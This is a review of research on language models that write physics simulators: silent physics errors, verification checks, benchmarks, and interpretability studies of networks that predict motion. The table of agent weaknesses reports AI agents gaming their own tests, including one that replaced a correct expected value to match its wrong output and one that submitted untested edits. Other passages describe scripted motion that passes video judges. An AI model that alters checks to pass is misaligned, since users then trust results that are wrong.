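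Good code for an event doesn't help much either if the recordings don't show that event. Bai and Xiong had a language model write general rules for walls, linked arms and gripping. The rules all passed tests on artificial scenes, but adding them lowered the average success rate from 91.8% to 88.0%. The fitting program still had to estimate the rules' constants from the recordings, which never showed how wide the gripper opens. It set the gripper's radius to 0.40 metres, more than three times the length of one of the arm's links.

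Average error can also obscure a program's mistakes on rare events. In the task with the T-shaped block, 87% of the recorded contacts are with the bottom bar, but the planner has to push the sides to turn the block. When the researchers judged programs by their average error over all transitions, the revised programs succeeded in 45.9% of trials. When they gave each side of the block equal weight, using the same recordings and starting rules, the success rate was 80.0%.

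A more direct remedy is to test the program in the situations where the planner will use it. Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information in which a faulty program passed 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. For a physical scene, this would mean carrying out a few of the actions the planner chooses and adding the results to the recordings.

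### Does better prediction lead to better decisions?

Evidence from video games is mixed on whether a more accurate program helps a planner do better. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that imitate four Atari games. For each possible action, the program predicts where the player will be 8 or 16 frames later. Another language model reads these predictions and picks an action. The researchers compared this with PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small rule programs, and with a language model that predicts the result without running code.

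In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game with ladders, ropes and moving skulls, the new program predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. The player reached five of the eight goals with both methods, and also when the planner could look ahead in the real game, so more accurate predictions couldn't have helped the planner reach more goals.

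Accuracy can matter with a stronger planner. Claude 4 Sonnet reached all eight goals when it looked ahead in the real game, but only five with each of the three learned methods. A program that was right about two-thirds of the time was apparently not accurate enough to make a difference.

Across four games and five planners, Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of results in which one method predicted better than the other. The better predictor did better in 16 pairs, equally well in 28 and worse in 12. The difference between 16 and 12 could easily be chance.

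Each result also comes from a single attempt, and the scores vary a lot. In the shooting game *Assault*, one planner scored 21 points when it used the real game to look ahead and 63 when it used a language model whose predictions were almost always wrong. Differences of that size between single attempts are weak evidence of which method is better.

Some of the failures occur because each program predicts a single future, while enemies in the games move and appear at random. An action can therefore look safe in the prediction and still be fatal. Small mistakes also add up over the 8 or 16 frames.

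## What can be wrong with a simulator that runs without errors?

A program can run to the end, draw a plausible scene and still simulate the wrong physics. Python stops with an error message if a variable is missing, but not if gravity points the wrong way, so someone has to look for errors in the physics.

### Six silent errors

The examples below use the ball dropped from 1.225 metres, except where the table mentions another object.

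| Kind of error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong term | Air resistance has the wrong sign during the fall | The ball lands at 5.29 metres per second instead of 4.56 |
| Wrong coefficient | A solid ball rolling down a ramp 1 metre high has the rotational inertia of a hollow one | It reaches the bottom at 3.43 metres per second instead of 3.74 |
| Wrong boundary condition | The contact test uses the centre of a ball 10 centimetres wide | The ball sinks 5 centimetres into the floor before it bounces |
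| Wrong initial condition | The clip begins 0.1 seconds into the fall, but the program starts the ball from rest | The ball lands 0.09 seconds late |
| Unstable numerics | Explicit Euler moves a weight on a spring | The weight gains energy in every cycle |
| Scripted motion | The program computes a height, then replaces it with a stored one | Changing gravity has no effect |

The error in air resistance is easy to make, because the formula for drag contains the square of the speed and squaring a number removes its sign:

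```
a = -g - k*v*v          # wrong: drag always pulls down
a = -g - k*v*abs(v)     # right: drag opposes the motion
```

The two lines give the same answer while the ball rises, but the first line adds drag to gravity while it falls. If k limits the true falling speed to 9 metres per second, the faulty program makes the ball land faster than it would in a vacuum. But the two falls differ by only 0.025 seconds, less than one video frame.

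Scripted motion can look like simulation even in the code:

```
v = v - g*dt
y = y + v*dt
y = path[frame]         # replaces the computed height
```

*WorldSolver*, the benchmark in which agents write their own solvers, prohibits keyframes, precomputed trajectories and motion tables made for a particular scene. This ban is hard to enforce by looking at the output, because a stored path that came from a correct formula matches the footage and conserves energy. Reading the code exposes the stored path, and so does an intervention such as changing gravity.

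### Recovering the equations from a program

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often language models make silent errors. They collected 220 requests for engineering simulations, such as heat conduction, flow through porous rock and the bending of solids, each paired with an expert solution. The models had to write input files for MOOSE, an engineering simulation platform.

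A MOOSE file lists the terms of the equations one by one. One entry adds heat conduction, another adds a heat source, and a third fixes the temperature of a wall. This makes it possible to recover the physics without running anything:

1. A checking program looks up each entry in a table that gives the term it adds to the equations.
2. It finds the coefficient of each term, even if the file defines it elsewhere as a material property.
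3. It puts the equations into a standard form. For example, it combines two conduction terms that act on the same temperature.
4. It compares the result with the specification item by item and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved.

In one file written by GPT-5.4, the checker found a diffusion coefficient of 1 where the specification had 30. With this error, heat would spread 30 times too slowly in a scene that changes over time.

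The researchers also tested the checker itself. They rewrote the expert files in 962 ways that left the physics unchanged, such as renaming variables, and the checker's verdict never changed. They also put 1,313 errors into the files. The checker flagged 1,286 of these and accepted none of the other 27.

Each model wrote 220 files, and the counts below cover those that ran:

| Model | Satisfied every check | Unresolved items only | Violated the specification |
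|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 27 | 59 of 145 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 13 | 66 of 112 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 6 | 55 of 91 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37 | 9 | 97 of 143 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75 | 18 | 40 of 133 (30%) |

The last two models first wrote down the specification as they understood it, so their results aren't strictly comparable with the others. A file counted as having run if it started solving the equations, even if it didn't finish. But among the files from the first three models that did finish, between 39% and 56% violated the specification.

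Those three models produced 180 faulty files in total. Of these, 104 had wrong coefficients, 83 had wrong boundary conditions, 30 had errors in the terms of the equations, and 24 had wrong initial conditions. Some files had more than one kind of error.

Most of these errors led to wrong solutions. Song and colleagues ran the files for a subset of 98 requests and compared the solutions with the expert ones. Of the 63 faulty files they could compare, 56 gave solutions that were off by more than 1%. The median error was 1.93 times the size of the correct solution, so answering zero everywhere would have been more accurate. By contrast, 42 of the 48 files that passed every check gave solutions within 1%.

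The error rates probably overstate how often a current coding agent would fail, because each model answered once without running its file, and the OpenAI models had reasoning switched off. Experts make silent errors too. The researchers had to correct 38 terms in 34 of their own reference solutions.

A checker like this also needs a correct specification. In a second experiment, each model wrote its own specification from the request, and the checker reported where the code differed from it. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, this worked worse than asking the model to check its own code. Often the specification was wrong, and the model changed correct code to match it. More files ran after these edits than after the self-checks, even though their physics agreed less well with the expert solutions. When the checker used the expert specification instead, its reports worked better than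 self-checking for all four models in that test.

The method works because MOOSE gives each term a name. A custom simulation in Python has no such labels, so someone has to work out what its update rule means. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They made a faulty copy of each of 32 short solvers for heat, waves and fluid flow by flipping a sign, adding a false term or disabling a numerical step, and all the faulty copies still ran.

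At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly judged 93% of the solvers by reading them, and running the code added about two percentage points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, correctly rejected a solver, its explanation missed every real defect 31% of the time, even at its high reasoning setting. It often noticed the effect of a flipped sign but blamed another part of the code. Berman and colleagues used textbook-style programs, so these results may not hold for a long simulation with several materials.

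### What conservation checks catch

If the only forces on a ball in flight are gravity and air resistance, its total energy can't increase. The ball with faulty drag starts with 12.0 joules per kilogram and reaches the floor with 14.0, so tracking its energy reveals the mistake. The same check doesn't reveal the wrong rotational inertia, because the program uses the wrong value to compute both the motion and the energy of the spin, and the total stays constant.

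*WorldSolver* applies checks of this kind to 168 tasks based on 61 computer graphics papers. The scenes include smoke, hair, cloth and stacks of blocks. The agent gets the geometry, the physical parameters and the drawing code, and must write the solver without using an existing engine. A vision-language model scores 20 frames of the resulting video. Numerical checks, typically three to five, then score the positions, speeds and forces that the solver recorded. The agent doesn't know which laws the checks will test.

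GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working solver for 82% of the tasks, but only 41% scored at least 60 out of 100. The figures were 79% and 37% for Claude Opus 5, and 38% and 8% for Kimi K2.7 Code. The agents had 30 minutes per task and were told to make at most two rounds of corrections, so more time might have raised these scores.

In a billiards task, GPT-5.6 Sol's solver scored 99.5 for its video but failed the momentum check, because the change in the balls' total momentum didn't match the outside forces the solver recorded. The failure shows that the balls' motion or the recorded forces are wrong, but not which.

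A simulation can pass conservation checks even if almost nothing in it moves. In one task, moving air should spin a rotor and leave a spiral of smoke. The rotor in GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation barely moved, but the simulation got a perfect physics score because nearly all the forces and changes in motion were close to zero and therefore balanced. In another task, a stone arch that collapsed got almost the same physics score as one that stayed up. In both tasks, the failure showed up in the video score.

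### Smaller steps, limiting cases and formulas

Running a simulator again with a smaller time step shows how much of the result comes from the stepping. Suppose semi-implicit Euler computes how far the ball falls in 0.4 seconds:

| Time step | Distance fallen | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.8232 m | |
| 0.01 s | 0.8036 m | 0.0196 m |
| 0.005 s | 0.7938 m | 0.0098 m |

Halving the step halves the change. If this continues, the remaining changes add up to another 0.0098 metres, bringing the result to the exact answer, 0.784 metres. If the changes don't shrink, the method is unstable, the steps are still too large, or the scene is chaotic.

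This check doesn't test whether the equations are right. If the agent had typed 8.9 for gravity instead of 9.8, the results would have settled just as closely on 0.712 metres.

The same idea applies to the size of the cells into which a solver divides space. Two of the MOOSE files that satisfied every check gave solutions that differed from the expert's by about 100%. In both cases, the physics happened in a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick, but the model's and the expert's grids had cells 1 to 5 millimetres wide. Neither solution was reliable, and running either one with a finer grid would have revealed this.

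A limiting case is a setting for which the answer is already known. With a restitution of 1 and no air, the ball should return to its starting height. With no friction, a sliding block should never slow down. The choice of case matters, because some cases hide the error. The faulty drag program gives correct results when k is zero, because the faulty term disappears. A very long fall reveals the error, since the ball's speed should level off at 9 metres per second but instead grows out of control within about a second and a half.

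An agent can extend this check to a whole motion by simplifying the scene until it can derive a formula for the motion. It then runs the simulator on the simplified scene and compares the output with the formula over time. If they agree, the agent can add back what it removed, such as a second ball or wind.

The simulator can also expose a mistake in the formula. Suppose an agent calculates the time between bounces as v/g, which covers only the ball's rise, instead of 2v/g. The formula then puts the second impact at 0.9 seconds, while the simulator puts it at 1.3. Comparing the two methods is useful because they tend to fail in different ways, since the formula has no stepping error and the simulator doesn't depend on the algebra of the solution. However, they will agree on a wrong answer if the agent uses the same wrong restitution in both.

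Most of these checks also work for analytic programs:

| Check | Derived formula | Fitted path |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantities | Yes, using speeds worked out from the formula | Yes, if the curve is smooth enough to give reliable speeds |
| Smaller time steps | No, because there are no steps | No, because there are no steps |
| Limiting cases | Yes | No, because it has no physical parameters to change |
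| Comparison with the other method | Yes, with a simulator | Yes, but only for this one motion |

Energy is worth checking even when the motion comes from a formula instead of a simulator. For a pendulum that starts at 90 degrees, the small-angle formula gives 23% more energy at the bottom than at the start. Checking the formula against the simplified law would not reveal this problem, because the formula satisfies that law exactly.

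### How agents test their own code

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 programming tasks that use the finite element method. The tasks came with detailed specifications and covered problems such as bending plates, vibrating solids and metals that deform permanently. In separate runs, the models wrote tests for the same kinds of program. A test counted as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones.

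Writing good programs and writing good tests turned out to be different skills. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. For GPT-6 Astra, 82.4% of programs were correct and 82.6% of tests succeeded.

The researchers then let six of the models work as agents that could run and revise their code. In 1,020 attempts, the agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. Most of the failures involved tests that covered too few cases or checked only general properties:

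| Weakness | Share of wrong programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and correct rigid movement as proof that its formulas were right |
| Test shares the program's error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
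| Agent excuses a failed test | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Changes after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited an update rule and submitted it untested |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

A program could have more than one weakness. Language models labeled the weaknesses, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 programs, so the percentages are approximate.

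Hamdi and colleagues also tried making a second agent responsible for the tests. The tester had the specification and could run the program, but it couldn't see the source code or the first agent's reasoning. Only the tester could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, 79 of 85 programs were correct. When each model worked alone and wrote the program in a single response, Astra got 70 right and Fable got 74. But the study didn't include either model working alone as an agent, so part of the improvement may come from being able to run the code.

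In one run with the roles reversed, comparing a program with a single formula missed two errors. Fable's first solver for a rubber-like solid matched the exact solution for an evenly stretched block to about eleven decimal places. Astra exposed the first error by testing other loads and grids, and the second by moving every point on the solid's edge sideways by the same amount. The inside should have moved with the edge but ended up in the wrong place, which led Fable to a wrong derivative in the code.

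### Why a convincing video is weak evidence

Many benchmarks judge programs by the videos they produce, because this works for any kind of program and needs no access to its internal state. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, to judge machines that other models had built in Blender. In one task, each model received a picture of a chain reaction with 4 to 13 stages, such as ramps, dominoes and seesaws, and had to make it work. The judge gave each stage up to 10 points for moving correctly and triggering the next.

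| Model | Programs that ran | Score for the chain reaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra as an agent | 99% | 5.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as an agent | 100% | 4.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | 91% | 2.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | 93% | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, single response | 88% | 0.09 |
| Kimi K3, single response | 79% | 0.00 |

GPT-6 Astra repaired technical faults in the code of the single responses without changing the design. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, these repairs raised the share of programs that ran from 2% to 88%, but the score rose only from 0.00 to 0.09. Most of its programs therefore ran without producing a working machine.

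Even the higher scores don't prove that one stage caused the next. A program could make a seesaw tip on a schedule, at the moment a ball lands on it. Peng and colleagues point out that preset animation can reproduce simple motions without the underlying mechanism, but a judge that sees only the picture can't reliably detect this. A better test would be to move the ball's starting point slightly and run the program again, because in a scripted scene the seesaw would still tip even if the ball missed it.

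*ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulation with video generation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the videos. Its system has separate agents to plan a scene, write a program for the PyChrono physics engine, describe the video, and review the result. Gemini judged 82.5% of the system's 80 scenes fully correct. Pika, the best of ten video generators, got 52.5% on the same scenes.

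The gap is large, but several things favoured the simulator. Wang and colleagues selected scenes from categories that the engine can handle. The judge belongs to the same model family as the agent that inspected the videos during development, so the system may have learned to fix what this judge would notice. The clips also differed in length, and a short one may have ended before the required event. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that such a judge "scores appearance, not dynamics".

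In one scene, for example, the judge rejected a snapping twig because it seemed to bend. The twig was made of rigid pieces joined by breakable links, so the pieces themselves could not have bent. It is harder to find scenes that the judge wrongly accepted. If an accepted scene has the wrong friction, nobody will notice unless they examine the simulation itself.

The system runs a program that scans the recorded positions for sudden jumps, steady sinking, contacts that keep jittering and objects that never come to rest. If the video agent reports that a scene is frozen, the system checks the recorded positions before changing the code. These checks catch many numerical failures, but a block with the wrong friction can slide smoothly to a stop and pass all of them.

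The weakness of video judgements matters even more when they are used to train a model. *SimuScene* (2026) trained language models to write physical animations, using a vision-language model's judgement of the video as the reward. This reward can teach a model to make the right events happen, which many programs still fail to do, but it can't correct errors that the judge doesn't detect. For example, the correct and faulty drag programs land the ball less than one frame apart, so both would probably get the same reward.

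## Does the choice of method show what a model understands?

A convincing video reveals little about the physics in the program behind it, so the choice of method may seem like better evidence of understanding. The argument is that an agent that wrote a simulator must know the rule that turns forces into motion, and so understands the scene, while an agent that ran a curve through some points only copied what it saw.

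Liang and colleagues built *VisPhyWorld* on the related idea that a model's code is an explicit hypothesis about the physics, which anyone can run and try to prove wrong. That is a good reason to read and test the code, but it doesn't mean that choosing to simulate shows understanding.

In this section, a model understands a scene to the extent that it can predict how the motion changes when a cause changes. For the bouncing ball, it should predict that a softer floor lowers the rebound and that a heavier ball rebounds to the same height if there is no air resistance. The choice of method is evidence of understanding only if models that understand a scene write a simulator for it more often than models that don't understand it.

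Suppose models simulate 60% of the scenes they understand and 45% of the scenes they don't, and that before seeing the code, we put the chance that a model understands a scene at 50%. Finding a simulator in the code raises that chance to only 57%. Nobody has measured these rates, but we have many reasons to expect them to be close.

### Other reasons for the choice

The scoring rule is one possible explanation for a model's choice of method. An engineer who knows mechanics well might still trace an object's path instead of simulating it if the only goal were to match a clip. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra also scripted most motion in *DyCraft*, where it had no clip to match.

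A model's choice of method also depends on its effort setting. Shen and colleagues report in *4DCodeBench* that Astra wrote four times as many custom simulations at maximum effort as at low effort. Its average output rose from 13,000 to 67,000 tokens per scene, and the cost rose from $3.50 to $11.30. Both settings use the same model, so if its method showed what it understood, it would have to understand four times as many scenes at maximum effort.

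The same link appears across models. Among the 18 entries, the share of custom simulations correlates more strongly with average output length (a rank correlation of 0.65) than with overall score. Part of the reason must be that a solver takes more code and debugging than a spline, which is also why a model trained to finish quickly might avoid solvers it could write.

The available software probably led some agents to write simulations. Of the roughly 670 custom simulations, 155 ran on Taichi and 102 on Warp, the simulation libraries named in the instructions. Rerunning the benchmark without these libraries would show how many of those agents would have written a simulation anyway.

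Habits from training could explain why different companies' models vary so much in how often they write simulations. GPT-5.6 Terra never wrote one and Qwen3.8 Flash did for nearly half of the scenes, yet their overall scores were almost the same. The choice of method therefore probably doesn't show which scenes a model understands.

A model can also recall a solver it has seen many times. Nearly half of the custom simulations used an established method, and sample code for these methods is easy to find. Recalling a suitable solver and getting it to run takes skill, but it doesn't require working out the physics of the scene. In *PhySimCode*, models were much better at stating laws correctly than at identifying the laws that governed the video.

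Testing an agent on an unfamiliar law would help to separate recall from reasoning. The block from earlier sections starts at 2 metres per second, and ordinary friction stops it after 1.02 metres. Suppose the footage instead shows the block moving through thick oil, where its deceleration in metres per second squared always equals its speed in metres per second. It approaches a point 2 metres from its start but never quite stops. An agent that recalls the usual code for a sliding block will make it stop too soon, and no friction coefficient will reproduce the whole motion.

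### What a formula can show

Calling a physics engine can require less knowledge of physics than writing a one-line formula. To simulate a throw in Blender, an agent enters a mass, a starting speed and a direction, and the solver computes the motion. To calculate the distance with a formula, the agent has to know that a ball thrown on level ground without air resistance travels v²·sin(2a)/g, where v is the starting speed, a is the angle of the throw and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

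The formula also shows how the distance depends on each input. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, an angle of 45 degrees gives the longest throw, and the mass has no effect. An agent with a physics engine could discover the same facts by simulating many throws, but not from a single run.

An agent may also have recalled this formula, since it is standard in introductory textbooks. A derivation for an unusual scene is better evidence of understanding. For the two balls dropped one above the other, an agent has to work out that the lower one bounces first, find where they meet, and notice that the formula stops applying there. Writing a custom update rule for that scene would show much of the same knowledge.

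A fitted path shows the least about what a model understands, although fitting one still takes some judgement. An agent that puts a sharp corner in the curve at the moment of the bounce has recognized the impact, while one that draws a smooth curve through the floor has missed it.

### Do people simulate?

Psychologists also disagree about how people reason about physical scenes. Shen and colleagues write that humans simulate the scenes with an approximate internal physics engine, but other researchers dispute this. If people reasoned only by simulation, it would be the natural form of physical understanding.

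The best-known evidence for mental simulation comes from Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding*. They showed people towers of ten blocks and asked whether each would fall. They then simulated each tower many times, with small random errors in the blocks' positions. The average result correlated with people's answers at 0.92, compared with 0.64 for an exact simulation. People often expected precarious but stable towers to fall. The noisy simulations also predicted that these towers would fall, because moving a block slightly can bring one down.

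*Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) compares the mind to a video game engine, which takes shortcuts to save time. An engine may treat a complicated object as a simple box, or stop updating an object that has come to rest. Similar shortcuts could explain some human errors even if people do reason by mental simulation.

Davis and Marcus argued in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) that simulation is both too weak and too strong as a theory of human reasoning. It is too weak because people often reach conclusions with far too little information to run a simulation. For example, people can tell that water will stay in a sealed bottle during a bus ride without knowing the bottle's shape or the bumps in the road. It is too strong because people make large, systematic errors that an accurate simulation would not make.

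*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) reports an error of this kind. In the first experiment, 60 people watched videos of physical scenes and judged the chance of one event, or of two events both happening. They consistently rated the pair as more likely than the single event, which is logically impossible. Further experiments with 180 and 100 people gave similar results. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), by members of the same group, describes three more experiments whose results conflict with simulation theories.

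Someone who ran many simulations and counted the results couldn't make this mistake. If a ball hits a block in 60 runs out of 100, it can't hit the block and knock it over in 70, because those runs are among the 60.

People may simulate when they picture a tower falling and use rules or rough impressions for other questions, which would fit both experiments. Davis and Marcus concluded that simulation is at most a small part of a larger system. If people can understand the sealed bottle without simulating the water, an agent's use of a formula or a rule isn't evidence that it fails to understand the scene.

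Researchers in the tower experiment also inferred people's method from their answers, much as a benchmark judges a program by its video. Noisy simulation predicts those answers well, with a correlation of 0.92, but another process could give similar answers. Researchers can examine a neural network more directly by reading and changing its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

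### How a small network predicts a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. Each network received a series of positions and speeds and had to predict the next ones. The researchers then looked for signs of three possible rules:

- A linear multistep method combines several earlier states and their rates of change.
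- A Taylor expansion approximates the next state with the first few terms of a series.
- A matrix exponential calculates the next state exactly from the current one.

For a spring without friction, where w is its angular frequency, the exact rule is:

```
x_new = x*cos(w*dt) + (v/w)*sin(w*dt)
v_new = v*cos(w*dt) - w*x*sin(w*dt)
```

Suppose the weight completes one cycle per second and starts from rest 1 metre from the middle. After a quarter of a second, the exact rule puts it in the middle, while a third-order Taylor expansion puts it 23 centimetres past the middle. The training data included steps as long as a full cycle, so a network that used such an approximation would often be badly wrong.

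Each rule multiplies the earlier states by certain coefficients, so a network that uses the rule should represent those coefficients in its activations. The researchers tested this in four ways:

| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the coefficients can be read from the activations (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of that readability with the networks' accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
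| Largest share of the variation in activations that the coefficients explain | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing with activations rebuilt from the coefficients | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The last test is the most informative because it changes the network instead of only observing it. If the researchers replace some of the network's activations with numbers calculated from a rule's coefficients and the network still predicts well, those coefficients probably contain the information it needs. When the researchers also changed the time step used to calculate the coefficients, the networks' predictions followed the change best if the coefficients came from the matrix exponential.

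The experiment doesn't show that the networks step through time instead of using a formula, because all three candidate methods calculate the next state from earlier ones. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to use the analytical solution, which gives the position directly from the time elapsed since the start, and they didn't test for it.

The difference is small here because the exact rule is the analytical solution evaluated one step ahead. A program that applies this rule repeatedly is a simulator by the definition used for coding agents, although the rule is a derived formula with no stepping error.

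The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The coefficients of the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in activations, compared with 78% without friction. Kantamneni and colleagues say this limits how far their main result generalizes.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict motion almost perfectly without learning a law that it can apply elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planetary orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

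The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points. A model that had organized the orbits by Newton's law should learn this quickly, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but this model predicted the forces poorly.

In a larger version of the test, Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which depends on a mass but not on distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search itself worked.

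The extra training tests how the network learns a new task, which may differ from how it predicts orbits. The network might calculate something equivalent to a force when it predicts orbits, but in a form that the extra training couldn't use. Even so, it couldn't calculate forces, which a person who had learned Newton's law from orbits could do.

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were also wrong.

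The calculation is easy for a model that uses the right law. In the paper's sample prompt, the planet is 26.99 units from the sun at one moment, and the number given is 0.0000291. Multiplying that number by the square of the distance gives 0.0212. At the final moment the planet is 25.62 units away, and dividing 0.0212 by the square of that distance gives 0.0000323.

A coding agent could try this law and check it against the other known values in a few lines of code. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three language models, so they probably had trouble connecting it to an unlabelled list of numbers. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Qwen3-Coder similarly failed to propose the right law for a robot arm until its prompt included a list of standard mechanisms. In both cases, judging the models only by their final answers would underestimate what they could do with a hint.

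### Curve-fitting and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the form of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit appeared in its internal map as a fuzzy cloud. That makes it hard to calculate a distance, and even harder to calculate a force that depends on the distance squared.

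Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates and added a little noise to the training data. This kept small errors from growing when a network used its own predictions as input. They then varied how many past positions a network could see, and measured how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its activations (1 is perfect):

| Positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
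|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to estimate the planet's velocity, and a simulator needs only the position and velocity to compute the next step. Liu and colleagues therefore call the network given two past positions Newtonian. They call the one given 100 Keplerian, after Kepler, who found that planets' orbits are ellipses. That network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

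The networks that were given more positions predicted better far ahead, because fitting a whole curve averages out the noise. The network with the more force-like, Newtonian method therefore predicted ordinary orbits less accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian kind would do better in situations unlike the training data. The difference should appear if a second planet passed close by, because the orbit would stop being an ellipse while the law of gravity stayed the same.

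### Information that a network doesn't use

Reading a quantity from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In the bouncing-ball simulator, for example, anyone can calculate the ball's energy per kilogram at every step from the stored height and speed, as g·y + v²/2, but the program doesn't use the energy to compute the motion.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found the same thing in a network that predicts the next state of a pendulum. They could read the pendulum's energy from the activations almost perfectly. They then replaced the part of the activations that carried the energy with the value from another state, and measured whether the prediction changed to match. The correlation was −0.01, so the network did not use that energy signal to make its prediction.

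The researchers then trained a new output on the same activations to predict the highest angle the pendulum would reach, which depends on its energy. Overwriting the same part now changed the predicted angle almost exactly as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. This result applies to the new output, not to how the original network predicts motion. It shows that information essential for one task can be useless for another.

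The next state follows from the angle and speed alone, so ignoring the energy isn't a failure. But Liao and Cao also compared networks that all encoded the right quantity perfectly and found that only some of them used it. How much a network used the quantity correlated with its accuracy on unfamiliar data at 0.97. Two of the networks differed in that accuracy by a factor of 7.2.

In their orbit study, Liu and colleagues could read forces from the network when it was given two positions, but they didn't test whether changing those forces would change the predicted orbit. The sun's pull at any given position was also the same in every training example, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. The network may deserve the name "Newtonian", but the measurements don't establish that.

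There is also some evidence from a general language model. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-14B a text record of the positions of three weights joined by springs. The model had to predict the third weight's next 32 positions while receiving the true positions of the other two. Its predictions improved as the record of past motion grew from 32 steps to 512.

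Some of the model's activations correlated with the energy of the system, and more strongly when the model was given more past motion. The activations that correlated most strongly with energy also had more influence on the predicted numbers, as estimated from how sensitive the output was to each activation. Activations that correlated with position showed no such pattern, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying numbers from the prompt.

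The link to energy could still be indirect. A spring's energy grows with the square of how far the weight swings, so an activation that tracked this distance would also correlate with energy. Researchers could separate the two by comparing systems whose weights swing equally far but whose springs differ in stiffness.

Changing activations directly gives stronger evidence. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes work on large networks trained on physical simulations. In that work, adding or subtracting a single pattern of activations during a prediction could induce or suppress a physical feature, such as vorticity (the local spinning of a fluid).

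These experiments don't establish what a large coding agent does. Most of the networks were small and learned one narrow task, and all had to produce the numbers themselves. A coding agent can write `F = G*m1*m2/r**2` and leave the arithmetic to the computer, so its activations need not contain the force on any planet. It can also use the correct law but misread the planet's position from the video. Probing its activations while it writes code might show whether it represents gravity, but not whether the finished program would correctly predict the motion around a heavier sun.

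### Testing the programs under changed conditions

Shen and colleagues suggest changing the starting conditions and outside forces, and predicting further ahead, as ways to test whether an agent's understanding transfers. A test of the link between method and understanding would also have to keep the scene and the model the same while varying the method:

1. Record each scene under its original conditions and under several changed ones, and show the agent only the original clip.
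2. Let the agent rebuild the clip by any method, and note which one it chooses.
3. Have the same agent rebuild it again with a simulator and with a direct function of time, on the same budget.
4. Keep the pairs of programs that match the original clip about equally well.
5. Announce a change in a mass, a force or an obstacle, and collect new predictions.
6. Compare these with the hidden recordings.

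As an example, a puck slides over frictionless ice at 2 metres per second and hits an identical puck at rest, head-on. With a restitution of 0.8, the first puck continues at 0.2 metres per second and the second leaves at 1.8. The table gives their positions one second after the collision, in metres from where they met:

| Change | First puck | Second puck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Second puck twice as heavy | −0.4 | 1.2 |
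| Both pucks twice as heavy | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Second puck removed | 2.0 | |
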